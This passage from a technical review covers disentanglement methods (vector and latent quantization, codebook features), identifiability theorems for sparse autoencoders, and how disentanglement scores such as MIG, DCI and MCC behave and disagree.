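The artificial factors and the balls' coordinates had jumps by design, so these experiments test whether Cliff works when its main assumption holds. Even then, its score for the balls was well below 100. Shapes3D is a weaker test of the theory because its factors take evenly spaced values, and the cliffs appear when the density estimate smooths this grid of points. Barin Pacela and colleagues also used D, which requires the true factors, to choose settings for Shapes3D, and they note that Cliff's third term closely resembles IOSS. Some of Cliff's advantage may therefore be unrelated to jumps. Neither MCC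 nor D measures the share of inputs assigned to the correct cell, which is what the theorem guarantees.

### Vector quantization

Other methods make the code itself discrete and have no comparable guarantee. The best known is the VQ-VAE, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2017. It learns a list of vectors, called the codebook, and replaces each encoder output with the nearest vector in the list. If the codebook contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), an encoder output of (0.8, 0.1) becomes (1, 0), and the decoder receives only (1, 0).

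Choosing the nearest codebook vector has no useful gradient, so training copies the decoder's gradient to the encoder. One loss term pulls the chosen vector towards the encoder's output, and another, the commitment loss, pulls the output towards the chosen vector. Codebook vectors can go dead, like the latents of a sparse autoencoder. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) describes a similar remedy, which moves a long-unused vector to an encoder output that the codebook represents badly.

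Nothing in this design separates factors. With three colours and three sizes, a codebook could assign one vector to each of the nine combinations, in any arrangement, so the vectors for "small and red" and "large and red" need not have anything in common.

### Latent quantization

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed giving each latent its own short list of permitted numbers. Each latent takes the nearest number from its list:

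zⱼ = the v in Vⱼ that is closest to the encoder's j-th output.

Two latents with three permitted values each give nine codes built from six numbers. When training changes one of those numbers, it changes all three codes that contain it, which encourages the decoder to treat that number the same way in each. The quantized-latent autoencoder (QLAE) combines this grid of codes with unusually strong weight decay, which penalizes large network weights.

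The grid alone does not determine what each latent represents. For example, suppose colour and size are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. One latent could store colour and the other could store whether colour and size differ. These latents are discrete and independent, and together they determine both factors, yet changing the colour changes both latents. Weight decay may help by favouring simpler mappings. In an experiment on four image datasets, removing it lowered QLAE's average InfoM from 0.76 to 0.63. InfoM is 1 when each latent carries information about only one factor. β-VAE scored 0.59 and VQ-VAE 0.58.

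In QLAE, Hsu and colleagues gave every latent ten permitted values. Some factors had as many as 40 values, and QLAE handled these by using several latents for one factor. Hsu and colleagues warned that all four datasets, like the model, have discrete factors and almost no noise. They also said they did not understand why QLAE worked so well.

In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024) found a smaller advantage when they reran QLAE with the network architecture they used for every method. They also introduced FactorQVAE, which uses one list of values for all the latents and adds a penalty on total correlation. The table compares InfoM scores from the two papers.

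| Dataset | β-VAE (2023) | QLAE (2023) | β-VAE (2024) | QLAE (2024) | FactorQVAE (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Isaac3D | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| MPI3D | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

QLAE's lead over β-VAE on Shapes3D shrank from 0.36 to 0.09, and on MPI3D QLAE fell behind. Baykal and colleagues say the differences from earlier results are too small to affect the overall conclusions, but this is hard to accept for QLAE. Its success seems to depend heavily on the surrounding network and its tuning. FactorQVAE did better on the two easier datasets, but none of the methods captured all the factors in MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm.

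Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), some of whom invented QLAE, also concluded that quantization was not enough by itself. *Tripod* replaces QLAE's learned values with a fixed, evenly spaced grid, which removes two terms from the loss. It adds one penalty for dependence between latents and another for decoders in which one latent changes the effect of another. Combining existing versions of these three ideas helped little, but with modified versions of all three, InfoM averaged 0.78 across four benchmarks.

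### Codebooks inside language models

A codebook can also replace the activations of a language model. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes one placed between the encoder and decoder of T5, a text-to-text model. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, went further and put codebooks in every layer of a transformer. For an activation vector a, each codebook finds the k vectors that point most nearly in the same direction and passes on their sum:

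a is replaced by c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ.

The codebook resembles a sparse autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents, but each code is either on or off. If the code d is the best single match, activations of 2d and 0.5d both become d, so the codebook discards their strength. The language model must also adapt to this restriction, so Tamkin and colleagues continued training the whole model. Training only the codebooks gave much worse results.

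They first used artificial sequences from a machine with 100 states. Each state was written as two digits and could lead to ten others. Each MLP layer of the model had 128 neurons, fewer than the number of states and state-digit combinations for which they found codes. Codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Replacing the codes in the MLP layers with those of another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to that state.

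The analysed version, with one active code per codebook, had the clearest codes but followed the machine's rules in only 63.7% of its transitions, compared with 96.8% for the original model. Allowing 128 active codes raised the figure to 95.8%.

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the attention layers of a language model with 410 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia. With eight active codes in each codebook, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. They found codes for months, names beginning with B and topics such as football. When they forced the football codes on, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%.

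Later researchers applied codebooks to recorded activations without retraining the language model. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, assigned one code to each word in a lower layer and trained a decoder to predict the activations in a higher layer. During training, they sampled from the five nearest codes, favouring closer ones, to keep more of the codebook in use.

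One code per word is easy to read, but that code has to represent everything about the word. Ten binary properties have 1,024 possible combinations and could require as many codes, whereas a sparse autoencoder could represent them with ten latents. The decoder in this method also receives the original lower-layer activations, so an accurate reconstruction does not show that the codes captured the information.

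Garg and colleagues tested the codes by removing the direction of an important word's code from the sentence's representation and measuring how far a classifier's accuracy fell. Across the 12 combinations of four language models and three datasets, their method caused the largest drop in five, ordinary clustering in three, a single-layer codebook in two and sparse autoencoders in two. On film reviews with RoBERTa, their method reduced accuracy by 93%, but the single-layer codebook reduced it by almost as much. On news articles with BERT, their method reduced accuracy by 13%, compared with 64% for a single-layer sparse autoencoder.

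## Proofs about when a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that each activation combines only a few atoms. This assumption is enough to identify a language model's features only if the activations determine the atoms and, once the atoms are fixed, each activation determines its code. The first condition can hold without the second, so a method may find the same dictionary every time and still assign different latents to the same sentence.

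### Finding the code when the atoms are known

Take four atoms of length 1 in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5.

The activation (3, 3) equals both 3d₁ + 3d₂ and √5d₃ + √5d₄. Both codes are exact and have two active latents with positive values, so they can't be distinguished by reconstruction error or L0. The second code would have a lower L1 penalty, because its values add up to about 4.5 instead of 6, but that isn't evidence that the model uses d₃ and d₄.

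If two different codes reconstruct the same vector, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of atoms that sums to zero. If every code has at most k active latents, this combination involves at most 2k atoms. Codes are therefore unique if no group of 2k atoms contains an atom that is a linear combination of the others. Real reconstructions are inexact, so codes are also hard to tell apart when an atom is close to a linear combination of the others.

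The simplest measure of this is coherence, written μ, which is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms of length 1. It is 0 if all the atoms are perpendicular and about 0.89 in the example. A classical result guarantees that a code is the only one so sparse if it has fewer than

½(1 + 1/μ)

active latents. In the example this comes to 1.06, so the guarantee covers only activations that lie along a single atom. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) compares the threshold with how well training recovers ten known waveforms. Different waveforms had a coherence of 0.31, which puts the threshold at about 2.1. The learned waveforms had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.94 with the true ones (1 is a perfect match) when fewer than that were active in a stretch of signal, and 0.56 when about five were.

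The coherence threshold is too strict for many language model SAEs. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, cite a 1974 bound by Welch on how far apart atoms can be. For K atoms in N dimensions, it implies that the average squared dot product between different atoms is at least

(K − N)/(N(K − 1)).

With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, coherence cannot fall below 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents, fewer than SAEs of this size often use.

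The restricted isometry property is less demanding because it considers groups of atoms, in which small overlaps can partly cancel. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most 2k non-zero entries. In words, the activation must have nearly the same length as its code, as it would if the atoms were perpendicular. For just two atoms, δ is the absolute value of their dot product.

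If two codes both reconstruct an activation to within ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, so the inequality limits the difference between the codes to 2ε/√(1 − δ). With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.28. In the four-atom example, the code (3, 3, −√5, −√5) produces the zero vector, so δ is at least 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply. Checking the property directly is infeasible for a large dictionary, because with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 there are about 10¹⁷⁰ groups to test.

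### Finding the atoms from the activations

Suppose two features, s and t, always occur together and nothing else is present. The activations lie in a plane, and many other pairs of directions in that plane would reconstruct them equally well. If other inputs combine s with a third feature, u, their activations lie in a second plane. The two planes meet only along the direction of s, so the data determine that direction.

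Classical theorems on dictionary learning require features to occur in varied combinations. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), exactly sparse codes with well-spread combinations of features determine the dictionary up to order and scale, even with some noise, but network activations violate these conditions because their features co-occur. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that the dictionary can still be recovered under one common kind of co-occurrence, in which a specific feature never occurs without a more general one.

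### When two autoencoders must agree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. They construct a dictionary that includes four atoms arranged like those above. If the data use that part of the dictionary, then for any continuous encoder there is another that gives equally accurate reconstructions but activates different latents on some inputs.

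The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. The second encoder might also be too complicated for an ordinary SAE to implement. The theorem therefore doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that theory shows SAEs to be "highly unstable".

Their positive result uses a relaxed isometry condition. Instead of testing every group of 2k atoms, they take two inputs from the data, pool the latents active on either, and require the inequality only for pools that actually occur. The theorem concerns two SAEs that both meet this condition with δ below 1 and rebuild every activation to within ε. It further assumes that:

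- for every atom, some two inputs have that atom and no other in common, and no two atoms always occur together;
- the values of the active latents vary freely enough to fill a region of full dimension, so they are not, for example, always in the same proportions;
- the encoder gives the best possible values for the latents it selects, and the activations are bounded.

The two dictionaries then agree up to order and sign, and so do the codes, with errors that shrink to zero as ε does. The proof extends the argument about planes. Inputs that share the same k active latents lie near a k-dimensional subspace, and the second SAE must contain nearly the same subspace to reconstruct them. Where two such subspaces intersect in a single line, both SAEs must have an atom close to that line.

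The guarantee requires very accurate reconstruction. Even if δ is 0, the theorem's limit on ε is less than 0.007 for activations of length 1 and 40 active latents. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had an average squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.38. The theorem therefore explains what could make SAEs agree, but it does not apply to the SAEs they trained.

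The first version of the proof also contained an error. Nelson and colleagues found it after the paper's acceptance, while they were checking the proofs in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They had assumed enough variation among inputs with the same active latents in one SAE, but the proof needed enough variation among inputs with the same active latents in both SAEs. They fixed the proof by strengthening the assumption.

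### Testing a more stable autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues identify three obstacles to stable codes in ordinary SAEs and change the design to address each. One is that ReLU and TopK allow only positive values, so a trained dictionary often contains both an atom and its near-opposite, which brings the dictionary's coherence close to 1. AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs, so one atom can represent both directions.

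Ordinary training also does nothing to keep atoms apart. Nelson and colleagues add a penalty based on a group S of atoms,

R = (1/|S|) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²,

where S contains the 2k latents with the largest absolute values before the encoder sets most of them to zero. They call the SAE with AbsTopK and this penalty iSAE. The penalty is cheap to compute, but it measures average overlap, while the theorem depends on the worst combination. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, it reduced R from 0.183 to 0.114. For a group of 80 atoms, even 0.114 does not rule out a combination that adds up to zero.

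The third obstacle is the one-step encoder. In the example with three atoms at 120 degrees, it gave d₁ + d₂ a code half as large as it should be. Feeding the code back in can correct for the overlap between atoms. With ReLU and suitable feedback weights, repeated steps would raise the two values from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875, and on towards 1. A second version, iSAE-ME, uses five such steps with learned weights.

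Nelson and colleagues measured stability by training each design several times with different seeds and matching the atoms between runs. The table compares results on artificial data, made from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with results on Pythia-160M. "Atoms" is the average absolute cosine similarity of matched atoms. "Active" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

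| SAE | Artificial: error | atoms | active | Pythia: error | atoms | active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, iSAE-ME gave almost the same atoms and codes in every run even though its error exceeded the theorem's limit, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Running a slower search algorithm on the AbsTopK dictionaries raised the overlap in active latents from 0.487 to 0.914, which confirms that AbsTopK's one-step encoder had limited the overlap. The comparison with TopK is less fair, because the true codes included negative values that TopK cannot represent without extra atoms.

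The language model results are more mixed. iSAE was more stable than TopK but reconstructed the activations less accurately. iSAE-ME was more accurate but had less consistent atoms and active latents, although the values in its codes differed less between runs. The most stable design was AbsTopK without the penalty, but even its runs shared only about 31 of the 40 active latents between two runs on a typical input. The slower search was less consistent than the encoder this time, which suggests that the learned dictionaries were still poorly conditioned. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mostly from optimisation.

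### Whether the atoms are the true features

Two runs can agree on the same atoms without recovering the true features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study recovery itself in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that the features are independent and non-negative, that each is absent with probability S, and that features sharing dimensions point in opposite directions or form a polygon. Their SAE has tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. Under these assumptions, they derive a formula for the SAE's best solution, in which the atoms equal the true feature directions and the code is ReLU(DᵀDx), where x holds the true feature values.

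The code can be wrong even when the atoms are right. In one example, the first feature has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. Feature values of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) give the activation (0.5, 0.2) and the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third is recorded as zero. No decoding method could avoid this, because values of 1.0 and 0.8 for the second and third features produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0.

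In another example, three features at 120 degrees have the values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). The original values again can't be recovered, but the one-step encoder causes part of the error, since the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) would rebuild the activation exactly.

The formula appears to need another condition, such as atoms of fixed length. If each of the three features is present half the time with a value of 1, lengthening every atom by about 10% lowers the average squared error by a fifth, so the original atoms are not optimal. The loss of information in the examples does not depend on this point.

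Cui and colleagues prove that as the sparsity S approaches 1, the true directions become the unique best solution and the code recovers the features. This happens because almost every non-zero activation then contains only one feature, with no others to interfere. This is a much stronger condition than each feature being rare. If a model had 100,000 features, each present on one token in 2,500, an average token would still contain 40.

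Cui and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which gives less weight in the loss to activation coordinates that seem to mix more features. With this change, written descriptions of latents in Pythia-160M predicted when the latents were active more accurately, by 3.8 percentage points on average. This makes the latents easier to describe but does not show that they match true features.

### Matching how often a feature occurs

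In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that activations approximately determine the feature directions, up to order, scale and splitting, when several features can be present at once. They assume that each activation is a non-negative combination of at most s feature vectors, where s stays fixed as the number of features n grows. They also assume that the vectors are nearly perpendicular and that a feature's average strength when present is not negligible.

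The most restrictive assumption is that features rarely occur together. For any two features, the second must be present in far less than 1/√n of the first one's occurrences. With n = 10,000 features, that means far less than 1%. A feature for Paris probably occurs with one for France much more often than that, so ordinary language seems to violate the assumption.

In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. The condition therefore seems to matter for training as well as for the proof.

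A latent reliably learns a feature when it is active about as often as the feature occurs. A latent that is active too often also responds to other features. Chen and colleagues call this "neuron resonance" in the 2026 version, and the training method builds on it by adjusting each latent's bias until the latent reaches a target frequency. The practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, gives different groups of latents different targets.

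The recovery theorem covers a simpler procedure than Group Bias Adaptation, one that trains only the weights and uses one fixed bias for all latents. The theorem also assumes that the feature vectors are random and that features occur about equally often. In experiments on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues found that Group Bias Adaptation gave more consistent latents across seeds than TopK. An ordinary L1 penalty gave even more consistent latents in three of their four comparisons.

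### What next-token prediction determines

The theorems about sparse dictionaries start from the assumption that activations are sparse sums of features. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, start from the text. They suppose that discrete concepts, such as topic or language, generate both a passage x and the token that follows it. The concepts may influence one another in any way. If a model predicts the next token perfectly, its final activation is approximately

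f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b.

The bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values, given the passage. A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. With two binary concepts, such as language (French or English) and register (formal or informal), the list has four entries.

The approximation requires that the passage and next token together almost completely determine the concepts. The tokens' output vectors must also span the activation space, and the tokens used in the proof must differ little in what they reveal about the concepts. Liu and colleagues defend this last condition by arguing that each token depends on only a few concepts. The condition is less plausible for a word such as "Paris", which reveals far more about the topic than "the" does.

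The result gives some support to the linear representation hypothesis. If two passages differ in only one concept, the difference between their activations depends on how the model's probabilities for that concept change. But the result does not justify a sparse dictionary, because log-probabilities are rarely zero and A can mix them in any proportion. Twenty binary concepts also have about a million combinations, so without further structure the activation has too few dimensions for the log-probability of every combination to be recovered.

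Liu and colleagues propose using the theorem to evaluate SAEs. Since the concepts should be linearly readable, the performance of a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of a concept can serve as an upper limit for how well an SAE's latents should recover it.

### Fine-tuning a model to fit the conditions

Real activations evidently fit these theorems badly, since features co-occur, reconstructions are inexact, and atoms overlap more than they need to. Miller and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap by changing the language model. They started with an existing TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 atoms and 20 active latents, and trained it further on mathematics problems with a penalty on the squared dot products between atoms. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen atoms at each step.

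They then froze the atoms and inserted the SAE after layer 13 of the model's 26, so that later layers received only its output. They fine-tuned the attention layers and the SAE's encoder to work with the frozen dictionary. The SAE trained without a penalty had the most overlap, and stronger penalties steadily reduced it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between penalties.

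Miller and colleagues mainly wanted to change one feature without disturbing others, which is harder when atoms overlap. In one test, they replaced a latent for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua". The model then made Aquaman the letter writer in a word problem about Mike and still reached the correct answer, 624.

This suggests that low-overlap dictionaries are practical, at least for a model adapted to mathematics, but it does not show that they are unique. The penalty limits average overlap, so a few pairs of atoms could remain nearly identical, and reducing overlap between atoms does not stop features from co-occurring. The dictionary describes the fine-tuned model, and the original Gemma 2 2B may have used different features, or the same ones with more overlap.

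## How disentanglement is scored

If researchers know the factors that generated their data, they can score how well a trained model's latents match those factors. There are many such scores, and they measure different properties, so two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three properties. A code is modular if each latent depends on at most one factor, compact if each factor affects only one latent, and explicit if it contains enough information to recover every factor's value. Most researchers agree that a disentangled code should be modular, but compactness is more controversial. For example, a single latent that records an object's angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 when the object has barely turned. Recording the angle's sine and cosine in two latents avoids the jump but makes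 the code less compact.

### From a table to a number

Most scores begin with a table of how strongly each latent is related to each factor, and then reduce the table to one number. A common choice for the entries is mutual information,

I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v|z),

where H(v) is the uncertainty about factor v, and H(v|z) is the uncertainty that remains once latent z is known. A factor with two equally likely values has an uncertainty of 1 bit. A latent that determines it therefore has a mutual information of 1 bit with it, and an unrelated latent has 0.

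Suppose colour and size each have two equally likely values, and a model has three latents:

| Factor | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Size | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mutual information gap (MIG) comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each factor, it compares the two latents that are most informative about it:

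MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best latent; vₖ) − I(second-best latent; vₖ)] / H(vₖ),

where K is the number of factors. The gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for colour and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for size, so the MIG is 0.40.

Modularity, which Ridgeway and Mozer proposed in 2018, starts from the latents instead. If θⱼ is the highest mutual information that latent j has with any factor, its score is

1 − Σ I(zⱼ; vₖ)² / [θⱼ²(K − 1)],

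where the sum covers all the other factors. Latents 1 and 3 each carry information about one factor and score 1. Latent 2 scores 1 − 0.1²/0.6², or about 0.97. The average is 0.99.

The two scores differ because two latents share the information about size, but each encodes little else, so the code is modular but not compact. MIG can miss the opposite fault, where one latent encodes several factors. If a single latent took four values, one for each combination of colour and size, both rows of the table would read 1, 0, 0. The MIG would be a perfect 1, while that latent's Modularity would be 0. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) points out this flaw, and *FAVAE* (2019) reports it with simple data. A high β pushed all the factors into one latent and raised the MIG, so the *FAVAE* experiments exclude such models.

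Modularity does not depend on how much information the latents carry. Dividing every entry in the table by 100 would leave modularity at 0.99 but reduce the MIG to 0.004.

### Scores based on prediction

Eastwood and Williams's DCI (2018) consists of three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute them, researchers train a model to predict each factor from all the latents together, and record how important each latent was. Let Rⱼₖ be the importance of latent j for factor k, and let M be the number of latents. Then

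disentanglement of latent j = 1 − H(Rⱼₖ / Σₖ Rⱼₖ) / log K,

completeness of factor k = 1 − H(Rⱼₖ / Σⱼ Rⱼₖ) / log M.

Here H is the entropy of a set of proportions. It is zero when all the importance lies in one place and largest when it is spread evenly. The overall scores are averages weighted by the total importance of each latent or factor. Informativeness measures how accurately the model predicts the factors.

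Using the mutual information values above as importances gives a disentanglement of 0.81 and a completeness of 0.52. Disentanglement is lower than Modularity mainly because entropy gives more weight to small impurities than squaring does. Latent 2, for example, scores 0.41 for disentanglement and 0.97 for Modularity. Informativeness can't be determined from the table, because latents 2 and 3 might duplicate each other and together contain only 0.6 bits about size, or complement each other and contain the whole bit.

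Looking at one latent at a time can miss information entirely. In the earlier example, one latent stores colour and the other stores whether colour and size differ. Neither latent alone carries any information about size, so the mutual information table has only zeros for size. A model given both latents can still predict size perfectly, and DCI can then count both as important.

The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score, which Kumar and colleagues proposed alongside DIP-VAE, resembles MIG but measures prediction accuracy:

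SAP = (1/K) Σₖ (accuracy of the best latent − accuracy of the second-best latent).

Each prediction uses a single latent. Prediction accuracy is the share of variance that a linear regression explains (R²) for a continuous factor, and classifier accuracy for a categorical one.

Research on identifiability relies mostly on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each factor with a different latent, choosing the pairing that gives the highest average absolute correlation:

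MCC = (1/K) max over pairings of Σₖ |corr(vₖ, its paired latent)|.

A code that only reorders and rescales the factors has a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1. Rotating independent colour and size latents with equal variance by 45 degrees lowers the MCC to 0.71. The right version of MCC depends on how a theorem allows the latents to differ from the factors. If size follows a standard normal distribution and the latent is its cube, their ordinary (Pearson) correlation is only 0.77, but their Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, is 1. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports both versions and a third that also detects other nonlinear relationships. It also reports the R² from predicting each factor with all the latents. This R² is 1 for any invertible linear mixture, so it measures how well the latents predict the factors (explicitness), not whether they separate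 them.

### Scores that require interventions

Other scores require an experimenter to hold some factors fixed while changing the rest. For the BetaVAE metric, which Higgins and colleagues introduced with β-VAE, the experimenter chooses a factor at random and generates pairs of pictures that share its value. Latents that encode the shared factor should differ least within each pair. The absolute differences between the two pictures' codes, averaged over many pairs, form one training example for a linear classifier that predicts the shared factor. The classifier's accuracy is the score.

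The classifier can succeed even if the code omits a factor. Suppose the only factors are colour and size, and one latent records colour but none records size. The shared factor is colour if that latent is the same in both pictures of every pair, and size otherwise, so the classifier's accuracy is 100%.

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE metric closes this loophole. The experimenter fixes one factor across a batch of pictures and finds the latent that varies least, relative to its usual variance. A classifier then maps each latent to the factor that was most often fixed when that latent varied least. If there are two factors and the only latent encodes colour, that latent is picked every time, so the classifier can't distinguish the factors and its accuracy falls to 50%.

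Neither metric reliably detects mixed latents, though. If a 30-degree rotation mixes equally variable colour and size, fixing colour reduces the variance of one latent to a quarter and the other to three quarters. Fixing size does the reverse. Both metrics can therefore identify the fixed factor every time and give a perfect score. At 45 degrees, the two latents become indistinguishable and both metrics fall to chance. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports scores for hand-constructed codes. One rotated code scored 0.96 on the BetaVAE metric, 0.34 on the FactorVAE metric and 0.17 on MIG. A random code scored 0.34, 0.33 and 0.00, so the rotated code's FactorVAE score was close to chance.

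Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in trained models. Among 200 β-VAEs, one ranked above 75% of the others on the BetaVAE metric but above only 26% on MIG. Only its latent for size was well separated. It mixed the two position coordinates, and it had two latents for rotation that mirrored each other. They also found that averaging over more pairs raised the BetaVAE scores, narrowed the differences between models and changed their ranking. The BetaVAE metric also needs an encoder, which most generative adversarial networks (another kind of image generator) lack, according to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications*.

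The Interventional Robustness Score (IRS), which Suter and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how far a latent moves when other factors change. To test a latent for colour, the experimenter fixes the colour and records the latent's average value, then sets size to each possible value and notes the largest shift from that average. In outline,

IRS = 1 − (average largest shift with colour fixed) / (largest shift with nothing fixed).

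For example, let colour c and size s each be −1 or 1, and let the latent be c + 0.2s. With colour fixed, size can shift the latent by 0.2 from its average for that colour. With nothing fixed, the latent can be as far as 1.2 from its overall average of zero. The IRS is therefore 1 − 0.2/1.2, or about 0.83. If the latent were c + s, the IRS would be 0.5. Because the score uses the largest shift, one unusual combination of factors can lower it considerably.

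The table summarises what produces a high value of each score.

| Score | High when |
|---|---|
| MIG, SAP, DCI completeness | one latent is much more informative about a factor than the others |
| Modularity, DCI disentanglement | each latent is related to only one factor |
| DCI informativeness, R² | all the latents together predict the factors |
| MCC | each factor correlates closely with its own latent |
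| BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics | the latents reveal which factor the experimenter fixed |
| IRS | each latent barely moves unless its own factor changes |

### How far the scores agree

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest comparison of the scores, covering more than 14,000 models on eight datasets. On dSprites and two of its variants, the models ranked similarly on all the scores except Modularity and, to some extent, IRS. On the other datasets, the rankings were only mildly similar. The most similar rankings were between the BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics, and between MIG and DCI disentanglement. The IRS rankings did not match those from the other two intervention scores well, even though the properties the three scores test should be equivalent when the factors are independent.

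The agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising, because MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity. To see why they agreed, Locatello and colleagues applied several formulas to the same table. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness then agreed strongly, as expected from their definitions, and DCI disentanglement agreed with them less. The ranking therefore depends on how researchers fill in the table as well as on which formula they apply to it. For one model, the most entangled factors were object colour and size when measured by decision-tree importances, but wall colour and viewing angle when measured by mutual information.

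Compactness and modularity also tend to occur together in trained VAEs. Most of the models either gave each factor its own latent or mixed several factors across several latents. Few spread one factor over several pure latents, as in the worked example, so scores that agree closely on VAEs may still disagree on other kinds of model.

Individual models can still receive very different scores from different metrics. Locatello and colleagues compared a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on Shapes3D. When they changed one latent at a time and inspected the resulting pictures, the two models looked about equally disentangled. If anything, the DIP-VAE-I looked better, because one of the FactorVAE's latents also slightly changed the object's shape. The FactorVAE had the higher MIG, 0.66 to 0.33, but the lower DCI disentanglement, 0.77 to 0.94.

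Such disagreements matter when researchers use a score to choose a model's settings. Locatello and colleagues chose settings with one score and compared them with randomly chosen settings in new training runs on the same dataset. The chosen settings did at least as well in 81.9% of trials when they judged the runs by the same score, but in 62.1% when they used a different score. They recommend DCI, with importances from decision trees or mutual information, and ideally both.

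### Testing the scores themselves

Trained models are not ideal for testing scores, because nobody knows exactly what score each model should get. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, avoided this problem by generating the factors and constructing the codes themselves. Some codes only rescaled the factors, while others mixed them, omitted some, stored them several times or contained only noise. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 examples. They focused on MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement. Of the 62 papers on identifiability and causal representations that they reviewed, 25 used MCC, nine R² and two DCI.

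Correlated factors can make a mixed code look separated. Suppose the latents are c + 0.5s and 0.5c + s, where c is colour, s is size, and both have equal variance. If the factors are uncorrelated, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99, although the code has not changed. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, the MCC of mixed codes reached 0.97. They also offer a proof that the MCC approaches 1 as the correlation does, but the proof covers only mixtures like the one in this example. With the 45-degree rotation, the MCC falls from 0.71 towards 0.5 as the correlation rises, because c − s becomes almost unrelated to either factor.

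Other scores fail in different ways when factors are correlated. DCI disentanglement was close to zero even for moderately mixed codes, which made these codes hard to distinguish from ones that had lost the information. MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 for a perfectly separated code as the correlation rose to 0.99. R² was stable, so Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But R² does not measure whether a code has separated the factors, so it suits only researchers who can accept linear mixing.

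Another solution is to train on data with correlated factors and compute the scores on data in which the factors vary independently, as in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026). Without such test data, small changes in a score are hard to interpret. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that DCI fell from 0.84 to about 0.80 when some factors in Shapes3D were correlated. The model may have become slightly worse, but the correlation could also have lowered the score directly, and the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs.

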